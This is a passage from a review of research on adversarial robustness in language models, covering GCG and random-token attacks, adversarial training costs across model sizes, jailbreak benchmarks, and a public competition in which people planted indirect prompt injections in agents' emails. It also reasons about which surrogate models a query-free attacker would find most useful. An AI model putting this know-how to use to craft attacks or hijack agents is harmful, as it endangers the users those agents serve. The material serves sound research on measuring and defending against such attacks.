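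A difference of 2.4 points is small, and the paper doesn't give each version's score without the attack. A two-layer model normally answers far fewer questions correctly than a 24-layer one, so the largest model may well have lost more correct answers than the smallest. The figures also appear to contain mistakes. The row for the medium-sized BERT repeats the results given elsewhere for BERT-base, which is a different model. In every row, the F1 score is lower than the share of exact matches, which is impossible if both have their usual meanings.

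### Training data and the kind of attack

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), avoids most of these problems with accuracy. They tested reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that training can favour the better ones. They used 100 prompts for which every model already scored the good response above three bad ones. They compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2.

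Three of the attacks edit a bad response until it scores higher than the good one. They query the target heavily, with up to 512 steps and 256 candidates scored at each step. The fourth inserts a random, unrelated sentence into the good response, and succeeds if the score goes up at all:

| Parameters | Typos and shuffled words | Swaps chosen with gradients | Swaps that fit the context | Random sentence |
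|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the most resistant to all three kinds of editing, while the random sentences succeeded most often on the largest model. Testing only one kind of attack on two of these models could therefore lead to almost any conclusion about size.

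The random sentences are query-free because they came from Wikipedia and a collection of web pages and were chosen without using the target's scores. The last column is therefore some of the most direct evidence about query-free attacks on models of different sizes, and it suggests that the largest model is about four times as vulnerable as the smallest.

However, all of the sentences were inserted into the same 100 responses. If every inserted sentence raised the scores of two particular responses, those two alone would produce a success rate of 2%, so the whole difference between the smallest and largest models could come from one or two unusual responses. A rise in score can also count as a success when it is too small to change which response wins.

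Training data can matter as much as size. Tamber and colleagues also trained a reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Skywork's developers used. Random sentences raised its score 2.33% of the time, compared with 0.56% for the Skywork version, which was trained on 26 million comparisons between responses. This fourfold difference is about as large as the one between Skywork's 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

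In the same study, random sentences succeeded 31.2% of the time on a search model with 110 million parameters, 21.1% on a ranking model with 0.6 billion, and 2.33% on the researchers' reward model with 3 billion. These models do different jobs, so pooling them on one graph could misleadingly suggest that size gives strong protection.

Flan-T5 is T5 with further training on more than a thousand tasks, so comparing the two at the same size shows the effect of that training. Yang and colleagues found that Flan-T5 was easier to fool than T5 at four of five sizes. At 3 billion parameters, the attack on long film reviews succeeded 74.9% of the time on Flan-T5 and 64.4% on T5. They suggest that Flan-T5 had seen similar reviews in training, which made it easier for an attacker to find the words that mattered. If so, the weakness would mostly help an attacker who can see the model's gradients.

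### Too few models

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave the same 250 prompts to seven safety-trained chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some prompts were plain harmful requests, and the rest were disguised or reframed. Each model answered each prompt once, and nobody revised a prompt after seeing an answer, so the test was query-free in practice. With so few models, it is harder to tell a trend from chance.

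The correlation between size and success rate was −0.64, so larger models tended to give harmful answers less often, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The paper concludes that size does not predict robustness.

That conclusion is too strong. With seven models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant. By a rough calculation, these results are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.9 to +0.3, so they can't rule out a strong benefit from size or the absence of any benefit.

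The result also depends on what counts as harmful. The main success rate includes responses that the judge rated only partly harmful, which make up most of the total. If only responses rated fully harmful are counted, the correlation becomes about +0.3, so larger models look slightly worse. Only 2.6% of responses overall were rated fully harmful, so this figure is even less certain. The judge, Phi-4, was also the largest of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet properly checked its ratings against human ratings, and a preliminary check by one non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

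The seven models come from five developers, whose different training choices could easily hide an effect of size. Mistral and Qwen2.5 both have about 7 billion parameters, but the attack success rate was 62.0% on Mistral and 29.2% on Qwen2.5. The rates on the other five models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters, were between 17.2% and 30.8%.

### What carries over to query-free attacks

The GCG results show that attackers can find text that fools a model, but not how easily they could guess it. Almost every film review has at least one ten-token ending that fools the smallest Pythia model, but a query-free attacker would have to pick it from an enormous number that don't work, without testing any on the model. GCG's success rate of under 20% on the largest model isn't an upper limit for query-free attacks, because GCG can miss endings that work.

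RandomToken comes closer to what a query-free attacker can do, but 1,280 draws exaggerate the differences between models. If every draw has the same chance of success on every text, the rates compare like this:

| Success on one draw | Success within 1,280 draws |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 12% |
| 0.05% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 99.8% |

Two models with rates of 12% and 72% would look very different in a query-based test, but an attacker with one try per text would succeed against either of them on no more than one text in a thousand. However, if some texts are much easier to attack than others, a single try could succeed more often than the table suggests.

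A serious query-free attacker would prepare the text on a surrogate rather than use random tokens. A larger target's resistance to GCG doesn't necessarily show how many of the surrogate's weaknesses it shares. In the SemAttack test, text prepared on BERT fooled the two sizes of DeBERTa about equally often.

Li and colleagues tested three other question-answering models on passages altered to fool a T5 model, and the passages lowered those models' scores too. This part of the test was query-free, but it didn't compare different sizes of one model.

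The Pythia classifiers would be well suited to such a comparison. Researchers could prepare one set of altered texts using an unrelated surrogate model, give the same texts to all ten sizes, and count the errors on those whose original versions every model classified correctly. Because the models share their pretraining data and the texts would be fixed, differences in model family or search quality could not explain a difference between sizes.

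## Adversarial training at different model sizes

Without any defence, larger Pythia classifiers were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. Howe and colleagues then trained the same kinds of classifier on attacked text, using Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 7 billion. Every attack in these experiments queried the target model, so the results are only indirect evidence about query-free attacks.

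### How the training works

The training starts from an ordinary fine-tuned classifier and repeats the same round many times:

1. GCG attacks 200 texts from the training set, working against the classifier as it is at that point.
2. The attacked texts go into a pool with those from earlier rounds.
3. The researchers draw 1,000 texts, some from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean training examples.
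4. The classifier trains on these 1,000 texts with their correct labels.

In the first round, the mixture has 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones. The number of attacked texts rises to 800 by the fourth round and stays there. From then on, the pool contains more attacked texts than the mixture needs, so sampling favours recent and high-loss texts. The clean texts are included to maintain the classifier's performance on its ordinary task, and its accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

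Every round requires new attacks because the old ones stop working as the classifier learns. GCG also needs more iterations, each an attempt to improve the string of added tokens, so Howe and colleagues raised the number from 8 at the start of training to 64 at the end. For the main tests they used 128 iterations on 500 new texts.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds of adversarial training, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

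### Fewer examples but more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation in total, because the attack and the training both involve running the model, and larger models take more computation to run.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this by reanalysing the published data for eight Pythia classifiers, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The main analysis used the Spam task and measured how much training it took to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% and keep it there at the next test. If N is the number of parameters, then

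examples needed ∝ N^−0.42  and  computation needed ∝ N^0.60

The largest of these models has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. By these formulas, it needs about a twelfth as many examples but 33 times as much computation. The two results are consistent because the computation per example grows roughly in proportion to N, and N^−0.42 × N = N^0.58.

Pretraining compute grows even faster, in proportion to N. Adversarial training therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models are thus less efficient in total FLOPs, but more efficient relative to their pretraining compute.

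Larger models may have needed fewer examples because they learn more from each one, as Howe and colleagues think, but there are at least two other possible reasons. One is that larger models sometimes started out more robust. Where they did, they kept their advantage through the training but did not increase it. Suppose GCG succeeds 50% of the time against a small model and 20% against a large one, and training cuts the odds of success tenfold for both. The rates fall to 9% and 2.4%, so the large model gets below 5% first even though both gained equally.

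The other reason is that the training differed between sizes. To limit compute, Howe and colleagues ran only five rounds on the largest Pythia model and 60 on the smallest, and strengthened the attacks gradually over each run. By the fifth round, the largest model was training on attacks that had run for 64 iterations, compared with about 13 for the smallest. The largest model may have learned more from these harder examples. Canale also notes that the training procedure changed with size. A fairer test would give every model attacks of the same strength in the same round.

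### Attacks that were not part of the training

A defender who trains on GCG needs to know whether the classifier will also resist something else. Howe and colleagues tried several combinations, mostly on Pythia:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Small models improved from above 95% to below 75%; large ones hardly improved |
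| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the front | No size was reliably protected |

The more robust a model had become to GCG through training, the more robust it was to BEAST, and this relationship did not depend on model size. This result is encouraging, but BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG and, like GCG, adds its tokens at the end of the prompt.

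Small models gained more than large ones only when trained on random tokens. Howe and colleagues suspect that a small model, against which GCG succeeds almost every time, can improve a lot just by learning to ignore odd text at the end of a message. A large model may already ignore such text and need harder examples to improve further. The number of rounds could also have contributed, since the smallest model trained for 250 rounds and the largest for five.

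The third and fourth results concern the position of the added text. Moving it from the very end to 90% of the way through is a small change, and the larger Pythia models coped with it much better than the smaller ones did. The pattern depends on the task as well as on size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, coped with the move on Spam but not on Harmless, which is a harder task. When the added text came first, even the largest models failed. (This test was so expensive that the researchers ran it on only one training run per model.)

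Whether adversarial training carries over to unfamiliar attacks matters most when the attacks are query-free. A query-based attacker usually sends many failed attempts before one works, and a defender can record these and train on them. With a query-free attack, the first input the defender sees is the finished one, so the defender has to guess its form in advance. The attacker can put the adversarial text at the front instead of the end with no extra effort.

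We can't infer how often a query-free attack would succeed from the defense's failure against attack text at the front, because Howe and colleagues reran GCG on the trained classifier for each new position. Text prepared on another model might work much less often.

For a test that really is query-free, we can go back to the random sentences that Tamber and colleagues inserted into passages and chatbot responses. They trained three kinds of scoring model in several ways, then counted how often an unrelated sentence raised a text's score:

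| Training | Search model (110 million) | Ranking model (0.6 billion) | Reward model (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Typos and shuffled words | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
| Altered embeddings | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

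Training on token swaps, which are closely related to GCG, hardly helped against inserted sentences and made the ranking model very slightly more vulnerable to them. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated this vulnerability in two of the three models, even though the test sentences differed from the training sentences.

Training on inserted text also gave inconsistent protection against gradient-chosen swaps. Their success rate rose from 97.9% to 100% on the ranking model and fell slightly, from 95.3% to 92.0%, on the reward model. Near-total success is unsurprising because these attacks query the target thousands of times.

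Training on all the kinds of changes at once worked well against inserted sentences and didn't consistently reduce ordinary performance. But the training included inserted text, so we don't know how well it would work against a kind of change that none of the four methods covers, which is what a query-free attacker would look for.

Chat models seem to have a similar problem. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested safety-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The largest was much better protected against GCG than the smallest, but nearly as vulnerable to JailBroken, an attack that uses ready-made templates and takes far less compute. The JailBroken result is probably more relevant to query-free attacks, because the templates don't have to be fitted to the target.

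### Attack computation against defence computation

Both sides can spend more. Howe and colleagues asked how much more an attacker has to spend on GCG to keep succeeding on 2% of inputs as the defender spends more on adversarial training. They plotted one against the other on logarithmic scales, where the points for each model lie roughly along a line. If D is the defender's computation and A is the attacker's, a line with slope s means that

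A = c × D^s

With a slope of 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to double the attack. The slopes were below 1 at every model size tested, so the attacker needed less than a doubling to keep up.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.8, which is not a measured value, and that the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute as before. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the attacker has to use 2^8, or 256, times as much. The defender's compute has therefore grown by a factor four times as large as the attacker's. The defender is at an even greater disadvantage when the attack differs from the one used in training, such as GCG text placed 90% of the way through the prompt.

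Howe and colleagues nevertheless think defenders could win in the long run, because the whole line moves as models get larger. For the same amount of computation used in adversarial training, a larger model takes more computation to attack, which corresponds to a larger c in the formula. In the example, a model with a c four times as large would make up the difference, because the attacker would need 4 × 256, or 1,024, times as much computation as before. If the line keeps moving this way, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computation than defending it.

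This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues well beyond 12 billion parameters. Canale's analysis gives a small reason to doubt this, since the resources needed for defence may rise more steeply among larger models than among smaller ones, although that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The extrapolation also assumes that attackers don't find a much better algorithm than GCG, and that they use the kind of attack the defender trained on.

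The comparison between attacker and defender also depends on which computation is counted. The defender's total includes adversarial training but not the larger model's pretraining, which takes hundreds or thousands of times more computation. Leaving it out may be fair if the company wanted the larger model anyway. The attacker's total covers a single input, while the defender trains once to protect against every input.

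The comparison mostly doesn't apply to a query-free attacker, because a larger target doesn't increase the compute needed to run the surrogate. To find out whether adversarial training favours the defender in this setting, researchers would have to measure how often a fixed set of prepared texts still works after each round of training.

### Training on altered words or altered embeddings

The balance might also shift if defenders could produce attacked examples with less computation. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG requires a lot of it, and that methods which change a model's internal vectors need less. FreeLB, which appears in the SemAttack and AdvGLUE tests, is one such method.

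Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two approaches on BERT classifiers for film reviews. Three of their methods replaced words in the training reviews. Two others kept the words and used gradients to shift their embeddings slightly in a direction that increased the model's error. They also tried back-translation, which rewords a review by translating it into another language and back. Back-translation isn't adversarial, because the rewording isn't chosen to mislead the model.

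They then attacked each classifier with four word-replacement methods, including TextFooler. The table gives the average success rates, with ranges where there was more than one training method:

| Training | Success on short reviews | Success on long reviews | Training time, long reviews | Accuracy on long reviews before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 79 minutes | 93.5% |
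| Altered words | 56.1–57.2% | 49.2–59.5% | 1,494–1,601 minutes | 92.6–92.7% |
| Altered embeddings | 60.5–61.5% | 66.2–71.4% | 158–163 minutes | 93.2–93.8% |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 211 minutes | 93.4% |

Training on altered words gave better protection than training on altered embeddings but took about nine times as long. On long reviews, the classifiers trained on altered embeddings were easier to fool than the ordinary classifier. One likely reason is that the changes to the embeddings were tiny, probably much smaller than the distance between a word and its synonym.

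The averages combine very different results for different attacks. Against A2T, which uses gradients to decide which words to replace, the better embedding method cut the success rate on short reviews from 33.8% to 20.9%. Training on A2T's own examples cut it only to 27.6%. Against TextFooler on long reviews, the same embedding method raised the success rate from 80.6% to 94.7%. Training on A2T examples also raised it, to 86.5%, even though A2T and TextFooler both replace words with synonyms.

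Training on altered words lowered accuracy, especially on unfamiliar text. When trained on short film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews, the ordinary classifier was right 87.1% of the time, and the ones trained on altered words were right 80.4% to 83.6% of the time. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some replacements change the right answer, so the classifier learns from wrong labels. The better embedding method raised accuracy on Yelp to 88.2%.

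On long reviews, back-translation had a surprisingly low average attack success rate, the lowest of any method, and took a fraction of the computation needed to alter words. Training on varied wording might therefore protect better against an unknown attack than training on examples from one particular algorithm. But on short reviews back-translation did no better than altering words, and all four attacks tested used the target's outputs or gradients, so none was query-free.

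Query-free tests of training on altered embeddings also gave mixed results. FreeLB seemed to help against sentences prepared in advance with SemAttack but made almost no difference on AdvGLUE.

### Whether larger models gain more

Altinisik and colleagues tested only one size of BERT. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, tested ten models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They studied the effects of fine-tuning a model on one of these tasks before fine-tuning it on another.

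For each task, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on 600 examples. They fine-tuned another copy first on 12,000 examples from one of the other tasks, then on the same 600. They attacked both copies with TextFooler and A2T. This compares one stage of fine-tuning with two, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning in general affects robustness.

The extra stage usually made the models easier to fool. There were 12 comparisons per model, covering each task, each choice of earlier task and both attacks:

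| Model | Parameters | Average success, one stage | Average success, two stages | Comparisons in which success rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 48.8% | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 40.5% | 45.3% | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-2 Large | 762 million | 44.2% | 44.8% | 6 of 12 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% | 9 of 12 |
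| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% | 12 of 12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% | 8 of 12 |

In all three families, the largest model in the table lost less robustness than the smallest, but larger models were not always harder to fool. BERT-large was easier to fool than BERT-base after one stage and only slightly harder to fool after two.

The three largest models, GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2B and Phi-2, are missing from the table because Turbal and colleagues trained them with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Their results varied a lot, with attack success rising in 9 of 12 comparisons for GPT-2 XL but only 5 of 12 for Phi-2. Because the training method also changed, it is impossible to say how much of this variation is due to size.

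In a second experiment, Turbal and colleagues trained models on all three tasks in turn, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the training data. They concluded that larger models gain more from adversarial training. This seems to conflict with Howe and colleagues' finding that large and small models gained proportionally.

The figures give little support to that conclusion. Training with adversarial examples on all three tasks lowered TextFooler's average success rate by 4.7 percentage points on BERT-large and 3.2 on BERT-base. For RoBERTa, the drop was smaller on the large model (2.3 points) than on the base model (3.4 points). The GPT-2 Large results with and without adversarial training are identical to the last digit, which must be a copying error. A2T's success rate on GPT-2 Large appears to rise from about 36% to 91% with adversarial training, which is probably another mistake.

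Some of the other figures are also inconsistent. On hate speech, TextFooler cut BERT-base's accuracy from 78.3% to 30.4%, a success rate of 61%, but the table lists 87%. Given these problems, Howe and colleagues' finding of proportional gains is the better supported of the two, though it comes from a different attack and much more attacked text.

### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

Adversarial training also affects other people's models, because anyone who publishes an adversarially trained model gives attackers a new surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether these models make better surrogates than ordinary ones. They used only image classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers, and their attacks sent no queries to the target.

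They prepared altered images on four small models and tried them on eight larger ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table shows how often the targets still classified the altered images correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack:

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
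| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Images prepared on adversarially trained surrogates were more effective against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models rely on. They examined how one network classified an ostrich and found that the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and the background. An attack on features that most models use should transfer better, which fits the explanation of transfer that Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

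However, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, eight times the limit of 2 used in adversarial training. The low figure of 13.2% therefore doesn't show that adversarial training fails against the small changes it is meant for.

Using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) reached a partly different conclusion in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They agree that a defended surrogate works better than an ordinary one against a defended target, although the advantage of their least effective defended surrogate was only 4.6 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. But against ordinary targets, ordinary surrogates outperformed the best defended surrogate by 49 and 25 points.

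The size of the changes may explain the disagreement. On ImageNet, which both studies used, Fenaux and colleagues allowed changes of only 4 out of 255. Disrupting the shape of an ostrich's head probably takes a larger change than disrupting the texture of its feathers, so a defended surrogate may be useful against ordinary targets only when the attacker can make larger changes.

If Fenaux and colleagues are right, a query-free attacker benefits from knowing whether the target was adversarially trained, and a company may be safer if it doesn't disclose this. It isn't clear that this applies to language models, since an attack on text replaces or adds whole words instead of slightly changing every pixel of an image.

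## Transfer between weaker and stronger chat models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, showed that text optimised on open chat models could also make closed ones answer harmful requests. The surrogate in such an attack is usually smaller than the target or has had less safety training. A query-free attacker therefore cares more about whether attacks transfer from weaker models to stronger ones than about whether they transfer at all.

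### What it costs to attack a larger model

*Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026) measures attacks on chat models in FLOPs instead of tries. After each try, a judge model decides whether the target gave a harmful answer. The paper plots the share of requests that have succeeded so far against the computation used, and notes where the share reaches 50%.

One comparison used Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the larger model as on the smaller one, and its success rate after ten steps fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger. JailBroken, which uses ready-made templates, needed only 2.8 times as much computation, and its success rate after ten tries fell from 99% to 94%.

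Most of GCG's 20-fold increase in compute comes from the larger model needing about 15 times as much compute to run. GCG needed only about a third more steps. The 2.8-fold increase for templates is harder to explain, because the same number of tries should have taken about 15 times as much compute. The count may include the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whichever model is under attack. Refusals are also shorter than full answers, so failed tries on the larger model would use less compute. Either way, the 2.8-fold increase doesn't measure how much harder the larger model is to fool.

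Only the first attempt is query-free, because later attempts happen only if the judge found the previous answer harmless. The 94% result therefore depends on queries, even though the templates are fixed in advance.

If every try had the same chance of success, a 94% success rate after ten tries would mean about 25% per try, and 99% would mean about 37%. Two models that look almost equally vulnerable after ten tries could therefore differ much more on the first. The real first-try rates could be very different from these estimates, though. In one run in the paper, the first try was the plain request with no template. The template that worked on the tenth try had already failed on the second, so the ten-try rate partly measures how much a model's answers vary when the same template is repeated.

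### A small surrogate and a larger target

The researchers also ran GCG on a surrogate and gave the resulting text to Qwen3-8B. The success rate reached 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off.

The surrogate was probably Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which is named consistently in the results, figures and tables, although the description of the setup names Tulu3-8B-DPO. The difference matters because Tulu3-8B-DPO is as large as the target and comes from another developer, whereas the Qwen2.5 model is a sixteenth of the target's size and shares its developer.

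The paper concludes that the quality of the text and the robustness of the target limit the attack, rather than the amount of computation. But ten steps is a very short run for GCG, and a longer run on the surrogate might have produced text that transfers better. Howe and colleagues used 128 steps in their main tests of adversarially trained classifiers.

The 15% may also overstate the success rate for an attacker with one try. If a request counted as a success when any of the ten versions of the text that GCG produced during optimization worked, the average version succeeded between 1.5% and 15% of the time. Qwen3-8B might have answered some of the requests without any added text, so testing the plain requests would provide a useful baseline.

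### Safety training at a fixed size

*Risk Under Pressure* also compares versions of one model at different stages of training, which keeps size constant. The table shows success rates after ten tries on JailbreakBench. PAIR is an attack in which a second model rewords the request after each failure, so all three attacks query the target:

| Model | Parameters | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
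| Tulu 3, base model | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 8 billion | 34% | 40% | 51% |
| After training on preferred answers | 8 billion | 58% | 74% | 73% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 8 billion | 58% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 79% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 67% | 94% | 93% |
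| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 28% | 96% | 83% |
| Qwen3 with extra safety training | 4 billion | 63% | 74% | 84% |

Training affected the success rate of template attacks far more than model size did. The last two stages of Tulu 3's training raised the rate by 37 points, while making Qwen2.5 about 15 times as large lowered it by seven points.

The extra safety training for Qwen3 had mixed effects. Templates needed slightly more computation to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench (24.5 trillion FLOPs instead of 21.2 trillion), although their success rates against the two models after ten tries were within three points of each other. PAIR became clearly less effective, but GCG's success rate more than doubled. The researchers point out that the training used adversarial requests in natural language, which GCG's strings don't resemble. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but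 not why it made the model more vulnerable.

### A public competition to attack agents

The largest test of transfer between strong and weak models used agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios.

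In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether the agent's reply to the user gave any hint of it.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the agent's response and revise their text, so the competition itself was query-based. They also knew the whole conversation and the exact action required, which a real attacker usually wouldn't know.

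Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once, unchanged, on all 13 models and two others. Four models that can't process images skipped the scenarios that needed them. These are some of the results:

| Target | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
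| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning turned off | 35% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning turned on | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

The replay is close to a query-free test, but participants could have tried the same text on several models during the competition and adapted it to more than one. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so its 16% is the cleanest figure. (Kimi K2 without reasoning was also new, but the version with reasoning had taken part.)

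The rates also include attacks rerun on the model they had originally fooled. This matters little for Qwen but a lot for Claude Opus 4.5. About 67 attacks worked on Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those were probably among the 44 that had originally fooled it, since at least half of the 44 worked again. Attacks that had originally fooled other models therefore succeeded on it less than 2% of the time.

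### Which attacks transferred

Results varied greatly with the model that an attack had first fooled:

| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

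The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped to analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the one pair of chat models they compared.

An attack's success on Qwen3 VL seems to be almost no guide to whether it will work on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants attacking Opus directly succeeded on 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, 276 attempts would produce one or two successes on average, and zero would be quite common. The attacks that worked on Qwen may therefore have been no more effective against Opus than an ordinary attempt in the competition.

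Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models rely on simpler tricks. That may be right, but selection would produce a similar pattern. One success took about 200 attempts against Opus and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that succeed against the more robust model have passed a stricter test, so they should also work better on other models, as AdvGLUE's selected examples did.

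The asymmetry may also partly reflect which scenarios the attacks came from. In the main part of the competition, participants broke Opus, the strongest model, in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so its 44 attacks all come from those 13, which may be easy to attack on any model. Qwen's 276 attacks must come from at least 31 scenarios, because the replay included at most nine per scenario, and in many of these nobody had broken Opus. Comparing attacks from the two models within the same scenario would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

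The Opus sample is also small, at 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 44% could easily be 15 points too high or too low. Each attack ran only once per model, and many failed when rerun on the model they had originally fooled. Because the attacks weren't fully reliable even on Opus, success rates of 44% to 81% on other models are about as high as anyone could expect.

A weaker surrogate can be as useful to a query-free attacker as a strong one. At the competition's success rates, 1,000 attempts on Opus would yield about five successes, of which two to four would work on another model. The same number on Gemini 2.5 Pro would yield about 85, so even a 5% transfer rate would leave about four that work. An attacker who can send many messages might therefore do just as well with the weaker surrogate, but one with a single chance would do better with an attack that has fooled Opus.

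### Replays from late 2026

Two studies from September 2026 include tests of transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed the same attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents, which were supposed to refuse unauthorised payments. At three of its difficulty levels, only 83 of 2,809 attacks fooled any model. Of those, 43 fooled one model, 28 fooled two, and none fooled more than five.

The paper describes this as limited transfer. The attacks transferred much less than those that had beaten Opus, though still far more often than chance would suggest. A randomly chosen attack had about a 0.4% chance of fooling a randomly chosen model, but about a 9% chance if it had already fooled another model. Some of this increase may come from mixing easier and harder levels. Testing on a surrogate would have helped an attacker in this case, although most of the selected attacks would still have failed.

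The other study, *Climbing the Hill* (2026), trained an attacker model against one target and found that the attacker could also write successful prompt injections for models it had not been trained against, including GPT-6-Luna. In this case, the attacker's skill transferred rather than a fixed piece of text.

Around the same time, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which appears to be the one built from the competition. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and on open models. Anthropic took part, so it could have used some of those attacks in training. A better score could therefore partly result from training on them, and a new attack developed on an unrelated surrogate model would be a stricter test.

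### Size or safety training

In the competition, "strong" means hard to fool, not large. Developers don't publish the sizes of Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini, so outsiders can't rank the models by size. But Qwen3 VL, which has 235 billion parameters, was the easiest target in the replay, so resistance to transfer doesn't simply increase with size. Howe and colleagues likewise found that, without safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust.

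Ability doesn't explain the ranking well either. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Higher-scoring models were slightly harder to fool, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85%, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

Training seems the likelier cause, but the competition can't isolate its effect because each developer's models differ in many ways. Training against prompt injection also doesn't guarantee strong resistance. Meta trained SecAlign 70B to resist such attacks, yet the replay included 217 attacks that had succeeded against it, compared with 44 for Opus.

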